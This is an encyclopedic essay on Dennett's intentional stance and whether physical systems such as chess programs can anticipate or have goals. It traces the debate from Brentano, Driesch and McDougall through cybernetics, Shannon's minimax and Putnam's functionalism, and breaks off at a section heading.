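# The intentional stance and whether physical processes such as chess programs can anticipate or have goals

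## What is being asked, and the three test cases

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a thing will do. We ascribe beliefs and goals to it, assume it acts rationally on them, and work out what it ought to do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess-playing computer as his example, and philosophers have argued ever since about what the success of such predictions shows. Some think a machine we can predict in this way really has goals, while others think talk of its goals is only a convenient shorthand. This disagreement stems from an older one about whether wanting, intending and anticipating need something besides physical matter, or only the right organisation of ordinary matter.

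Suppose a chess program is playing Black, and White leaves a knight where Black can take it for free. The program moves its king instead. Before moving, it had searched the possible continuations and found that taking the knight would let White force checkmate in three moves. Did the program anticipate the mate? Most chess players would say yes without thinking about it. A programmer might reply that the program computed a number for each move and played the move with the highest one. That is true, but it doesn't show that the chess players are wrong.

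### The basic terms

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) gives everyday examples: his belief that South Bend, Indiana, has dreary weather is about South Bend, the lines on his map are about its streets and river, and the needle of his fuel gauge is about the petrol in his tank. The word is misleading because it suggests intending to do something. Intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, and intentions are no more central to it.

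Franz Brentano revived the term "intentionality" from medieval philosophy in 1874. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, he was puzzled that although a cause and its effect must both exist, a thinker can think of an object that doesn't. The mate in the example is such an object. Black avoided it, so it never happened and could not have caused the king to move. If the move was still about the mate, something already present in the machine must have stood for it.

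Brentano held that only minds have intentionality: "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." Fuel gauges look like a counterexample. Speaks thinks the best reply is to restrict Brentano's claim to *original* intentionality, which a system has in its own right, as opposed to *derived* intentionality, which its makers or users give it. The gauge is about petrol because people built it and read it that way. Philosophers still disagree about whether a chess engine's goals are also derived.

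A system's *substrate* is what it is made of, and its *functional organisation* is the pattern of causal roles that its states play between its inputs, its outputs and one another. *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) uses the example of a watch, which counts as a watch because of what it does, whether it keeps time with springs and gears or with a quartz crystal and a battery. Memory may be similar. Humans remember using the hippocampus, and bees using their mushroom bodies, a very different structure, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The definition of functional organisation includes relations between states because what one state does can depend on another. For example, someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but leaves it at home if she enjoys getting wet.

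*Anticipation* here means acting now in a way that depends on a prediction of what will or would happen later. A woman who packs her umbrella under a blue sky because the forecast gives rain for the afternoon is anticipating, whereas if she opens it when the first drops hit her, she is reacting. The words "or would" cover cases like the mate, which the prediction itself helps to prevent. In *Anticipatory Systems*, first published in 1985, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that organisms constantly use internal models of themselves and their surroundings to predict what will happen, and use those predictions to control what they do in the present. He was aware of the complaint that such talk brings purposes into science where they don't belong. It can also sound as if the future acts on the present. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, denies that anticipation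 violates causality, and the umbrella example shows why. The woman packs because of the forecast, which already exists when she does so.

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour serves to bring about some outcome. A marble rolling along a gutter towards a drain stops if a twig is in the way. A dog on its way to its bowl goes round a chair, and if the kitchen door is shut it tries the other door. The dog's route changes, but the outcome stays the same. Accounts differ on whether goal-directedness is a fact about the dog or about the best description of the dog.

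### Three claims that come apart

People who argue about whether chess engines have goals often run together three separate claims.

- Physicalism: having goals, or anticipating, needs no non-physical ingredient.
- Functionalism: the right functional organisation is enough, whatever the substrate.
- The claim about the engine: this particular system has what it takes.

A physicalist can reject functionalism. Philosophers in the 1950s did so when they proposed the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, much as water is H2O. An identity theorist doesn't believe in a soul or a vital force, but seems bound to say that a computer wants nothing, however its circuits are arranged, because it has no neurons. Functionalists regard this as species chauvinism, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), some philosophers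 now argue that the identity theory can admit more creatures than its critics assume.

Functionalism does not establish physicalism by itself either. A functionalist defines a mental state by its causes and effects and leaves open what plays that role, so a ghost with the right internal causes and effects would have the mental state. Functionalism is therefore officially neutral between materialism and dualism, the view that minds are non-physical. An argument from functionalism to physicalism needs the further premise that physical states can play these roles, and many materialists think it overwhelmingly likely that only physical states can. Machines have made it hard to deny that physical states can play a small range of them. In a chess program, the position on the board determines the score of each line of play, the scores determine the move, and electronic processes carry out every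 step.

It is less certain how far function is independent of material in actual nervous systems. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain, although their brains differ too much to share one kind of brain state. Critics have since examined the supposed examples one at a time. In a famous one, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of a visual cortex, so the tissue had changed along with its function. This weakens the case that the same mental capacity often has different physical bases in nature. It does much less to weaken functionalism as a claim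 that the right functional organization would be enough for a mental state, because that claim requires only that such differences be possible.

One can also accept both physicalism and functionalism and still doubt the claim about the engine. Dennett called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer, unlike any person or animal, is purely a machine for playing chess. A functionalist has particular reason to be careful, because on one functionalist analysis, wanting coffee means being disposed to order it when one has no stronger desire to avoid it. An engine that never weighs winning against anything outside the game may lack part of the role that wanting plays in people.

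Two engines can also arrive at the same move differently. One might leave the knight alone because it traced out the mate, and another because its programmers stored that position in a table with a recommended move. On the working definition, only the first program has anticipated anything. Someone has to inspect a program to find out which method it used.

### Goals and as-if goals

*When Bobby Fischer took on a computer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, annotates a game between Fischer and a computer and remarks that the machine did not try to save its bishop because it "sees" that a certain bishop move by Fischer will win a rook. The article's quotation marks are a common way of hedging between saying that a system has beliefs or goals and saying that it is useful to treat it as if it had them. Either can be true without the other. An electrician may find it handy to say that current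 wants to reach the ground, but nobody takes her to mean it literally. A person with total paralysis may badly want a glass of water, though knowing this will not help anyone predict the person's movements.

In 1971 Dennett committed himself only to the as-if statement. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and added that calling something an intentional system does not imply that it really has any. Someone who prefers to think about the computer's "information store" and "goal specifications" will make the same predictions.

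Saying that the computer possesses information is more cautious than saying it has beliefs, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Dennett pointed out that a man who owns the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* possesses the information in it in some sense, even if he knows no English. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, one already close to belief, because it uses the information to choose a move.

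In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) drew a related distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions of belief to machines. He called an ascription *legitimate* when "believes" carries the same information about the machine as it does about a person, and *useful* when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. A thermostat is one of the easiest machines to credit with beliefs because engineers know its structure, but ascriptions help most with things whose structure people hardly know.

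McCarthy also considered a program for which somebody has the complete listing. In principle, that person can work out everything the program will do by simulating it, without mentioning belief. In practice, the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and the person usually can't observe the program's current state. McCarthy granted that all his reasons for still ascribing beliefs to the program come from limits on what people can find out.

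If ascribing goals to a machine is a way of coping with ignorance, a better-informed observer could do without it, and it is hard to see how the goals could be facts about the machine. But McCarthy suspected that such ascriptions are never logically required for humans either, and few people conclude that humans have no goals. His notion of legitimacy offers an answer to this problem, since an ascription can be legitimate even when nobody has any use for it. That answer works only if we already know what it means to say that a person wants something.

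### Consciousness as a further question

Nothing so far depends on whether a chess engine experiences anything or minds losing. McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities one at a time, rather than as a single concept of mind, because the machines of his day had only a few such qualities and different machines had different ones. It makes sense to treat consciousness separately too. The working definition of anticipation requires a prediction and an action that depends on it, and a programmer can check for both without knowing whether the program feels anything.

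Showing that an engine has goals would show that it is conscious only if we added another premise, such as that nothing can have goals without experience. Given that premise, an engine with goals is conscious, or, as most people who accept it would rather say, an engine without consciousness has no goals. Some philosophers hold that all genuine aboutness depends on consciousness, and they would want to answer the question about consciousness first. A functionalist about pain will say that a system's organisation determines both whether it feels pain and whether it wants things, but that pain and wanting require different kinds of organisation. The textbook role of pain includes bodily injury, anxiety and wincing, and an engine could have everything it needs to pursue checkmate without any of these. Conversely, an itch is plainly a conscious state, yet, as Speaks notes, philosophers disagree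 about whether it is about anything.

### The three test cases

The chess engine predicts the positions that would arise after moves by either side, and the move it plays affects which of them come about. Nobody suspects that it contains a non-physical ingredient. Dennett observed that one could in principle predict its reply by tracing the input energy through the circuits until the machine printed a move, though the work would be pointless. So if the engine really does anticipate, anticipation needs no non-physical ingredient. If it does not, critics need to explain what is missing, which might be a special ingredient, a special material or just more organisation. Critics can also point out that the engine's world is tiny and that people chose its goal.

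A weather model calculates tomorrow's atmosphere from measurements of today's. Its forecasts are about tomorrow's rain at least as clearly as a fuel gauge's reading is about petrol. But when the model forecasts a storm, it does nothing to avoid the storm or prepare for it. The people who read the forecast do that, by closing a flood barrier or calling off a match, and one might argue that the model and its readers together make up a system that anticipates. The model is a useful test case because it predicts without acting. Anyone who thinks the chess engine anticipates simply because it predicts must say the same of the weather model or explain what acting adds.

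A brain both anticipates and has goals. A goalkeeper, for example, starts her dive before the striker's foot has met the ball. Everyone agrees that people anticipate and want things, so the brain can be used to test proposed definitions, and any definition that excludes the goalkeeper is a bad one. But people disagree about the brain's role. A dualist agrees that the goalkeeper anticipates the shot but denies that her brain is wholly responsible. An identity theorist attributes the anticipation to the neurons, and a functionalist attributes it to the way they are connected. There is also no program listing for the brain, so people know much less about how it works than about how a chess engine works, even though the brain is the only test case whose goals nobody doubts.

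## Feedback machines and the first chess programs, 1900–1970

Early in the twentieth century, several scientists believed that living things pursue ends in a way that no machine could. Besides appealing to how it feels to want something, they pointed to particular things that embryos and animals do, and argued that no arrangement of matter could do them. This made their position testable, because a machine that did one of these things would be a counterexample.

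### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 the embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the two cells of a newly divided frog's egg with a hot needle. The other cell grew into half an embryo. Roux took this as evidence that the egg contains a complicated structure, which cell division shares out piece by piece. Three years later Hans Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins. He shook the embryos hard at the two-cell stage, which killed one cell or separated the pair. At first a surviving cell developed as Roux's result would suggest. It divided into exactly half the normal pattern, with 8 cells at the stage where a normal embryo has 16, and formed a hemisphere. That evening the edge of the hemisphere began to bend inwards. By the next morning it had become a complete, swimming sphere, which grew into a complete larva, smaller than usual.

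Driesch also pressed eggs between glass plates, so that the first eight cells formed a flat sheet instead of two rings of four. This gave every nucleus different neighbours than usual, but the larvae developed normally.

These results looked like goal-directedness because the embryo reached its usual outcome by an unusual route, like the dog that goes round the chair to its bowl. Driesch at first held a machine theory of life, which he set out in 1896. He published his first openly vitalist theory in 1899, according to the encyclopedia entry *Driesch, Hans Adolf Eduard (1867–1941)*. *Entelechy and Energy* (2024) ties his vitalism closely to the energy physics of his day, so he wasn't simply rejecting physics.

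Driesch wrote that what a cell will become is *f*(*s*, *l*, *E*), where *s* is the size of the whole system, *l* is the cell's position in it, and *E* is a constant that fixes the proportions of the finished animal. He then considered whether *E* could be a machine, in the broad sense of a definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts. A piece of the embryo can make a whole animal, so that piece would have to contain the whole machine. But an overlapping piece can also make a whole animal, and so can many smaller ones, so each bit of tissue would have to be one component of the machine in the first piece and a different component in the next. Driesch thought this absurd, since no machine stays the same when someone removes or rearranges its parts. He concluded that *E* is not an arrangement of matter and called it *entelechy*, a word he borrowed from Aristotle for something that carries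 its end within itself.

Driesch's argument works by elimination, so it succeeds only if he ruled out every alternative. It rules out a machine that exists in a single copy, spread through the egg with each part in its place, but not one in which every cell holds a complete copy of the instructions and can detect its position. Under the rule "cells in the first third of the row become gut", 30 cells in a row of 90 become gut. If someone cuts the row down to 45, then 15 do, and the animal is small but complete. Driesch's own formula has this form, with *s* and *l* as the information that a cell needs and *E* as the rule. He did consider signals spreading inwards from the cut ends, but objected that they would build each end at its normal size and leave nothing for the middle. However, a cell can determine its relative position by comparing the signals from both ends, whatever the size of the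 whole. Biologists have since found that nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same DNA, and that chemical gradients in embryos provide cells with information about their position.

### McDougall's striving animals

The psychologist William McDougall argued in *A History and a Defense of Animism* (1911) that animals differ most from inorganic things in how they respond to obstruction. An animal that meets an obstacle varies what it does until something works. Even single-celled creatures do this. An amoeba that has come loose from a surface sends out long arms in every direction, and when one touches something solid, the amoeba draws in the others and flows towards that point. By contrast, a falling stone stops when it hits the ground, clockwork stops if someone pushes a spoke into its wheels, and a locomotive that runs up against a wall can at most go on pushing in the same direction.

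McDougall expected mechanists to reply that full knowledge of the amoeba's chemistry would explain all this. He called that hope ill-founded until they could give such an explanation in at least one case.

McDougall also argued from meaning. A solitary wasp digs a nest, hunts for a caterpillar and drags it home over rough ground, correcting her course after each detour. She passes the same landmarks out and back, but reacts to them differently depending on whether she is looking for a nest site, hunting or carrying prey. He concluded that each part of the landscape has a meaning for her that depends on her purpose, and he could not see how to describe either in chemical terms. He also reported an experiment that he was still running when the book went to press. People learned lists of nonsense syllables, sometimes while staying as passive as they could and sometimes while making an effort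 to learn. They behaved the same outwardly, but needed three to four times as many repetitions when they were passive.

The wasp and the syllables both show that behaviour depends on an inner condition as well as on what reaches the senses. To infer a non-physical mind from this, McDougall also needed the premise that no physical state could be that inner condition. He supported this premise mainly by pointing out that nobody had described such a physical state.

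### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was meant to predict from tracking data where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. This work led Wiener and Bigelow to write a short essay about purpose with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

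Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour from the outside, by relating an object's effects on its surroundings to their effects on it. They called behaviour *active* when the object itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour *purposeful* when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. In their view, not every machine is purposeful. A clock has a use, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because the goal is built into the way it runs.

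In *negative feedback*, the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. For example, a torpedo with a microphone on each side of its nose can use negative feedback to steer by the noise of a ship's propellers.

1. The ship is off to the right, so the right-hand microphone picks up a louder sound than the left.
2. The difference in loudness drives a motor that turns the rudder to the right.
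3. The torpedo swings to the right, and the two sounds become more nearly equal.
4. When they are equal the rudder straightens. If the ship turns away, the sounds become unequal again and the torpedo turns after it.

Suppose the torpedo starts pointing 20° away from the ship and each second turns through half of the remaining angle. Its error shrinks to 10°, then 5°, then 2.5°. If it instead turns through *k* times the error *e*, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. The error approaches zero when *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots by more each time. Its error grows from 20° to 30°, then 45°, then 67.5°, switching sides with each turn, and it misses the ship.

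Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure in a machine that chases a light, and compared it with the effects of damage to the cerebellum. A patient with this damage seems normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth, more widely the closer it gets, until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This counts in favour of their account, because it explains how purposeful movement breaks down and so does more than redefine the word "purpose".

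The torpedo partly supplies McDougall's single case. If a current pushes it aside, it turns back, which the locomotive at the wall cannot do. But it can make only one kind of correction, whereas the amoeba and the wasp try different things. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had already discussed nearly the same thesis in 1917, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

Some purposeful behaviour gets no signals from the goal once it has begun. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too fast to correct the movement by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues still thought that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, if only to aim the movement.

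### Prediction as a separate class

Following a target is different from predicting where it will go. The torpedo above turns towards where the sound is coming from, even if the ship is moving fast across its path. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify this as feedback without prediction, and they put the amoeba in the same class. A cat chasing a mouse does predict, because it runs towards where the mouse will be.

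Suppose the mouse is 6 metres north of the cat and running east at 3 metres a second, and the cat runs at 5 metres a second. If the cat heads for a point 4.5 metres east of the mouse's present position, it runs 7.5 metres and both animals arrive after 1.5 seconds. To aim there, the cat must in some way take into account the mouse's speed and direction as well as its position. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction, and said that throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They guessed that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can reach. What an animal can predict also depends on its senses. They thought a bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions, because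 smell gives it information only about space, not time.

The cat and the simple torpedo both pursue a target, but only the cat anticipates under the working definition. The weather model predicts but pursues nothing. A machine can therefore have either anticipation or purpose in the 1943 sense without the other.

The essay also dealt with an old problem about purposes, that they seem to make the future act on the present. Psychologists had met it in the law of effect, according to which animals repeat actions that have brought satisfying results. *An Introduction to Social Psychology* recalls that this law made people uneasy because it suggested "an effect that somehow causes its cause". Behaviourists concluded that science should do without purposes, and *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* describes how words such as "intention" and "goal-directedness" became taboo in psychology because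 of their connection with final causes. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this had discarded the useful concept of purpose along with the bad idea of final causes. The present difference between two sounds controls the torpedo, and the later collision with the ship plays no part in steering it.

### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) remarked that, by this definition, an object that stays still while other things move around it is behaving. He also noted that Rosenblueth and colleagues never defined "correlation", and that in ordinary use two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

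A firework rocket supplies its own energy and comes to rest in a definite spatial relation to a particular cow in a particular field, so an observer could interpret its flight as directed to that spot. Requiring negative feedback excludes the rocket, but an observer has to pick out a goal before there is any error to measure. Taylor suspected that people tacitly bring in human purposes when they pick out the goal of an inanimate thing. For example, we say that a torpedo's goal is the ship because we know what torpedoes are for.

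Feedback is also very common. *The Things We Do* traces it back to Ktesibios's ancient water clock, which needed a constant water level to keep time. It compares the device that held the level steady to a modern toilet cistern, in which the rising water lifts a float that shuts off the supply. Few people would say that the cistern has a goal in the sense that they do.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they asked readers to picture a car chasing a man down a road, driven either by a person or by mechanical sense organs and controls. Anyone watching would describe the car's behaviour the same way in both cases, so they saw no reason to credit only one of them with a purpose.

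The example works well against somewho judges purposes only by observing behaviour. Taylor's considered view was that a purpose also requires the agent to desire some outcome and to believe, perhaps tacitly, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He also pointed out that a person can know what he is trying to do without observing his own behaviour. If that is right, the two cars could differ in purpose even though they move alike. Whether a machine can have a purpose then depends on whether it could contain anything that functions as a belief or a desire, and a definition based on outward behaviour cannot settle that.

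### The mouse that isn't there

Israel Scheffler found a different fault in 1959. A cat might crouch at a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, when there is no mouse. Its behaviour is clearly purposeful, but it can't be controlled by signals from a mouse that doesn't exist, and it can't end in a correlation between the cat and that mouse. The cat would pounce if a mouse came out, but that doesn't do much to explain what is keeping it there now. Some human examples are even harder to explain by such signals. An inventor may spend thirty years trying to build a perpetual motion machine, which can't exist and so could never send him a signal.

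Scheffler noticed that the definition also has trouble with goals that do exist. The torpedo is closing on a ship, but it is also closing on a source of noise, a steel hull and four hundred sailors. The definition doesn't determine which of these the torpedo is pursuing. An experiment can help, since if the ship tows a noisy decoy and the torpedo follows that instead, noise was what mattered to its steering. But this test finds out what the torpedo's mechanism responds to, so it already depends on the torpedo's inner workings instead of the final condition.

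In 1943 the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thought works by means of models. An engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a load without testing the real bridge, by loading a small model or doing the calculation on paper. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of wheels and pulleys whose combined motion rises and falls in step with the tides of a harbour. It doesn't look like the sea, but its parts are related to one another in a way that matches how the causes of the tides are related. Craik thought that the brain similarly translates outside events into internal states, lets these lead to further states, and translates the result back into action or into an expectation. An animal with a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions can try out several actions in the model and carry out only the best.

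This suggests an answer to Scheffler. The cat waits because of a state in its brain that represents a mouse behind the wall. That state exists now and can affect the cat's muscles whether or not there is a mouse. The inventor's model of the machine is wrong, but it too exists and affects his behaviour. The same idea explains how the mate that Black avoided in the opening example could affect a move without happening.

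The drawback of relying on models is that one has to explain what makes an inner state a model of a mouse in particular. Someone relying on feedback alone could point to a ship, a torpedo and a measurable angle between them. Kelvin designed his machine to match the tides, and people read it that way, but nobody designed the cat's brain to be read. Craik's answer was that a model shares a similar structure with the thing it models, which an investigator can at least look for.

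### How a chess program uses moves that never happen

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a design for a chess program. In principle a machine could play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, but Shannon estimated that there are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so even one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and three moves by each side give about a billion. If the machine took a millionth of a second to examine each continuation, it would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move.

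Shannon's program therefore stops after a few moves and uses an *evaluation function* to estimate how good the resulting positions are. This formula gives each position a number, which is higher when the position is better for the program. His example counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracted the opponent's total, and made small adjustments for features such as weak pawns and the number of moves available.

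The program then works backwards from these numbers by a rule called *minimax*. On the opponent's turns, it uses the lowest number among the available moves, on the assumption that the opponent will choose that move. On its own turns, it chooses the move with the highest number. Suppose the program has two moves available, A and B, and looks ahead only as far as the opponent's reply.

| The program's move | Worth of each possible reply | Value of the move |
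|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 or 0 | 0 |

Move A can lead to the best outcome in the table, but only if the opponent makes a mistake. The value of A is the smaller of +3 and −5, which is −5. The value of B is the smaller of +1 and 0, which is 0. Since 0 is greater than −5, the program plays B.

The program plays B because of the reply worth −5, which never takes place, since the opponent can make it only after move A. The value of that reply still determines the program's choice. If it were +2 and everything else stayed the same, move A would be worth +2 and the program would play it.

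A present representation of a possible future causes the program's move, so no step in the process runs backwards in time. A second change to the example shows this. Suppose that the reply is as damaging as before, but a fault in the evaluation function scores it as +5. The program now gives A a value of +3 and plays it, exposing itself to that reply. The possible future is as bad as it was in the original example, and only the number in the machine's memory has changed. The machine acts as if it could see what is coming when its representation is accurate, but it blunders, as people do, when the representation is wrong.

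The design also provides what the torpedo lacked. Like McDougall's animals, the program varies its efforts when something blocks it, but it does so in the model, where it can reject a thousand lines of play before it moves a piece. McDougall's wasp reacts to the same landmark differently depending on her purpose, and a program using the same search may likewise choose different moves in the same position depending on whether it is set to play for a win or a draw. The program also has separate parts that do something like the two jobs that Taylor required. The search tree represents what would happen after each move, and the evaluation function determines which outcomes the program will act to bring about. Whether these parts deserve the names "belief" and "desire" is a further question, but the program has more inside it than the torpedo's tendency to turn towards a noise.

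All of this depends on the search. Some recent chess networks choose strong moves without explicitly searching through replies, so the worked tree example does not apply directly to them.

### The same program in different materials

Shannon's design does not specify what the machine should be made of. In 1952 Alan Turing had no computer that could run his chess program, so he played a game by following the program with pencil and paper. An electronic computer and a man with a pencil have little in common physically, but both can follow the steps of minimax and arrive at move B.

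Rosenblueth and colleagues had similarly concluded that one analysis of behaviour could cover both organisms and machines, however different they were inside. Organisms, they wrote, consist mainly of colloids and large protein molecules, and machines mainly of metals and simple molecules. A television receiver of their day formed its images by scanning, at a rate of about 20 million a second, like a retina with a single cone, while a human eye uses about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once. An engineer who wanted a robot that behaved like an animal would build it from metal and vacuum tubes.

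Hilary Putnam further claimed that they might also be the same inside, if described at the right level. In papers from 1960 onward, he compared mental states with the states of a computing machine. A *machine table* defines such states by listing the machine's output and next state for each combination of state and input. For example, such a table could describe a car-park barrier that charges £2 and accepts £1 and £2 coins.

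| | £1 coin | £2 coin |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | stay shut, go to state 2 | open, stay in state 1 |
| **State 2** | open, go to state 1 | open, return £1, go to state 1 |

State 2 is the condition of having received £1 towards the fee. The table defines it completely without specifying what the barrier is made of. State 2 might be a closed relay in one barrier, a raised lever in another, and an attendant who has made a note in a third. The table also shows how the same input can have different effects. A £1 coin opens the barrier in state 2 but not in state 1, much as a landmark affects the wasp differently on the way out and on the way home. A physical state that lasts from one input to the next is enough to explain this, without any non-physical factor.

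By 1967 Putnam was proposing that pain is a state of this general kind, belonging to a whole organism with sense organs for input and movements for output. He allowed the transitions between states to be probabilistic, because animals behave less regularly than simple machines. This was an early form of functionalism. His argument relied on the claim that different physical states can play the same role, which philosophers call *multiple realisability*. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs have different brains, and Putnam thought it far more likely that such distantly related animals share a pattern of causes and effects than that they share a chemistry.

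### Angry atoms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used the chess program to make the argument again in *Angry Atoms* (2008). He asked readers to imagine a hunter-gatherer who hears that people are made of tiny billiard balls. The hunter-gatherer knows that billiard balls push things, but would find it hard to see how they could make an angry man insult someone behind his back or plot against him for weeks, unless the balls were angry themselves. Yudkowsky thought that this gap was real for anyone without the idea of computation, and that saying "neurons process information" does not close it. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play chess without having little chess pieces carved on its transistors. A programmer who knows how search and minimax work has partly closed the gap, because she can see how parts that merely push one another can together work out a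 plan.

Yudkowsky limited the argument to angry behaviour and left experience aside. Some readers were still unpersuaded. One asked whether there was any reason to think that the brain contains an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. That is a fair objection to minimax as a theory of the brain, but it weakens Yudkowsky's main point less, since one example of planning by ordinary matter is enough to show that it is possible. Another reader thought that feedback devices and other machinery had already made a materialist view of behaviour possible before computers. That seems right for the pursuit of a present target, but a torpedo's steering does not show how anything could weigh a reply that will never be made.

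A commenter called mtraven objected that algorithms are not physical things. A program for finding prime numbers is the same program whether it runs on an Intel chip or on a suitable arrangement of Tinkertoys. The chip and the Tinkertoys have nothing physical in common, so the algorithm they share cannot be physical. If minds are algorithms, then a theory that was supposed to reduce the mind to matter instead identifies it with something that has "very little to do with the laws of physics".

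Several people replied. One compared algorithms with numbers, saying that nobody finds it mysterious that two apples, two computers and two Space Shuttles are all two. A commenter called latanius wrote that an algorithm is a mental model we use to describe what the physical systems running it have in common. Yudkowsky endorsed this answer.

Algorithms are not only in our minds, since a chess computer keeps running one when nobody is thinking about it. We make the model, but the similarity it describes is in the machines. In both the chip and the Tinkertoys, certain states lead to certain others in the same order, and would have led to different ones if the input had been different. Physical facts determine whether this is true of a given machine, because two physically identical machines in the same surroundings could not go through different steps. A property can therefore depend entirely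 on physical facts even if the things that have it are made of different materials. Being a hexagon is one such property, as mtraven himself observed, and being a hand is another, since a robot can have one.

mtraven granted that nothing about minds or hands is magical or non-physical, but still claimed that nobody could state a theory of them in the vocabulary of physics. That may well be true. A chess player explains move B by mentioning the reply to move A, and she would learn little from a list of voltages. But this is a claim about explanation, and Driesch and McDougall needed the stronger claim that matter alone could not produce the behaviour. Functionalists face a different worry, which is that this kind of organisation may be so easy to find that almost any object would count as running almost any program. The condition about what would have happened with different input is one way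 to resist this, because a rock whose changes happened to match one game of chess would not have answered a different move with a different reply.

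## Dennett's intentional stance, 1971–1981

People who play against chess computers explain a machine's moves by what it wants and what it has seen. While teaching at the University of California, Irvine, Dennett worked out a theory of why such explanations succeed. He recalled in Philosophy Now that when he first presented it in a seminar on Jaakko Hintikka's logic of belief, all but one of his colleagues attacked it. Hintikka's logic holds only for an ideally rational believer. Dennett's method starts from the same ideal, and much of the later criticism concerned how far real believers fall short of it.

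Dennett began by asking how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move, rather than what a belief is. He distinguished three strategies for predicting it, which he called stances.

### One move, three predictions

Someone wants to know what the program will do as Black in the earlier position, where Black can win a knight but would then be checkmated three moves later.

From the *physical stance*, she starts with the state of the machine, down to the charge in each memory cell, and uses the laws of nature to work out what it will print. She needs no assumptions about what the machine is for. The method would work in principle, but Dennett thought the number of variables would overwhelm any human calculator. People do take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong in a simple way. For example, they can predict without circuit theory that a machine full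 of flood water won't respond. It is also the usual stance towards the weather, an example from "Dennett's Ark" in the *London Review of Books*.

From the *design stance*, she reads the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part does its job. She can treat the parts as consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors, depending on how much detail she wants, and at the higher levels she can ignore what they are made of. This takes far less work than predicting from physics, but still a great deal. Following a search three moves deep by hand would mean scoring about a billion continuations. According to Dennett, by 1971 the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

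From the *intentional stance*, she asks what the best move would be. She assumes that the machine is working and well designed, and credits it with the aim of winning and information about where the pieces stand. She then notices the mate and predicts that the machine will leave the knight alone, which a decent player can do in a minute.

All three methods give the same answer if the program works properly and searches deeply enough. The table shows what happens when it doesn't.

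| Condition of the machine | What it plays | Design-stance prediction | Intentional-stance prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, looks three moves ahead | Moves the king | Right | Right |
| Works, looks only two moves ahead | Takes the knight | Right | Wrong |
| Looks three moves ahead, but a memory fault reverses the score of the mating line | Takes the knight | Wrong | Wrong |

The shallow program is following its instructions, so someone who reads them will foresee the blunder, but someone who only works out the best move will not. Neither person can predict the effect of the memory fault, because it is not part of the instructions or the aims of chess. A physical prediction would be right in every case, since it would take the faulty memory cell into account along with the rest of the hardware.

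Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, describe the choice of stance as a trade-off between efficiency and accuracy. People move from the physical stance to the design stance to the intentional stance to save work, and go back when the easier method gives wrong answers. They also found an ambiguity in the design stance. Sometimes Dennett only assigns functions to the parts of a thing, and sometimes he also relies on what its designers had in mind, which requires taking the intentional stance towards them. The difference affects what counts as a fault. Looking only two moves ahead is a flaw in a chess program meant for tournaments, but not in one written for beginners. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1987 that if malfunction always depends on somebody's intentions, the design stance tends to collapse into the intentional one.

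### Goals, constraints and information in, a move out

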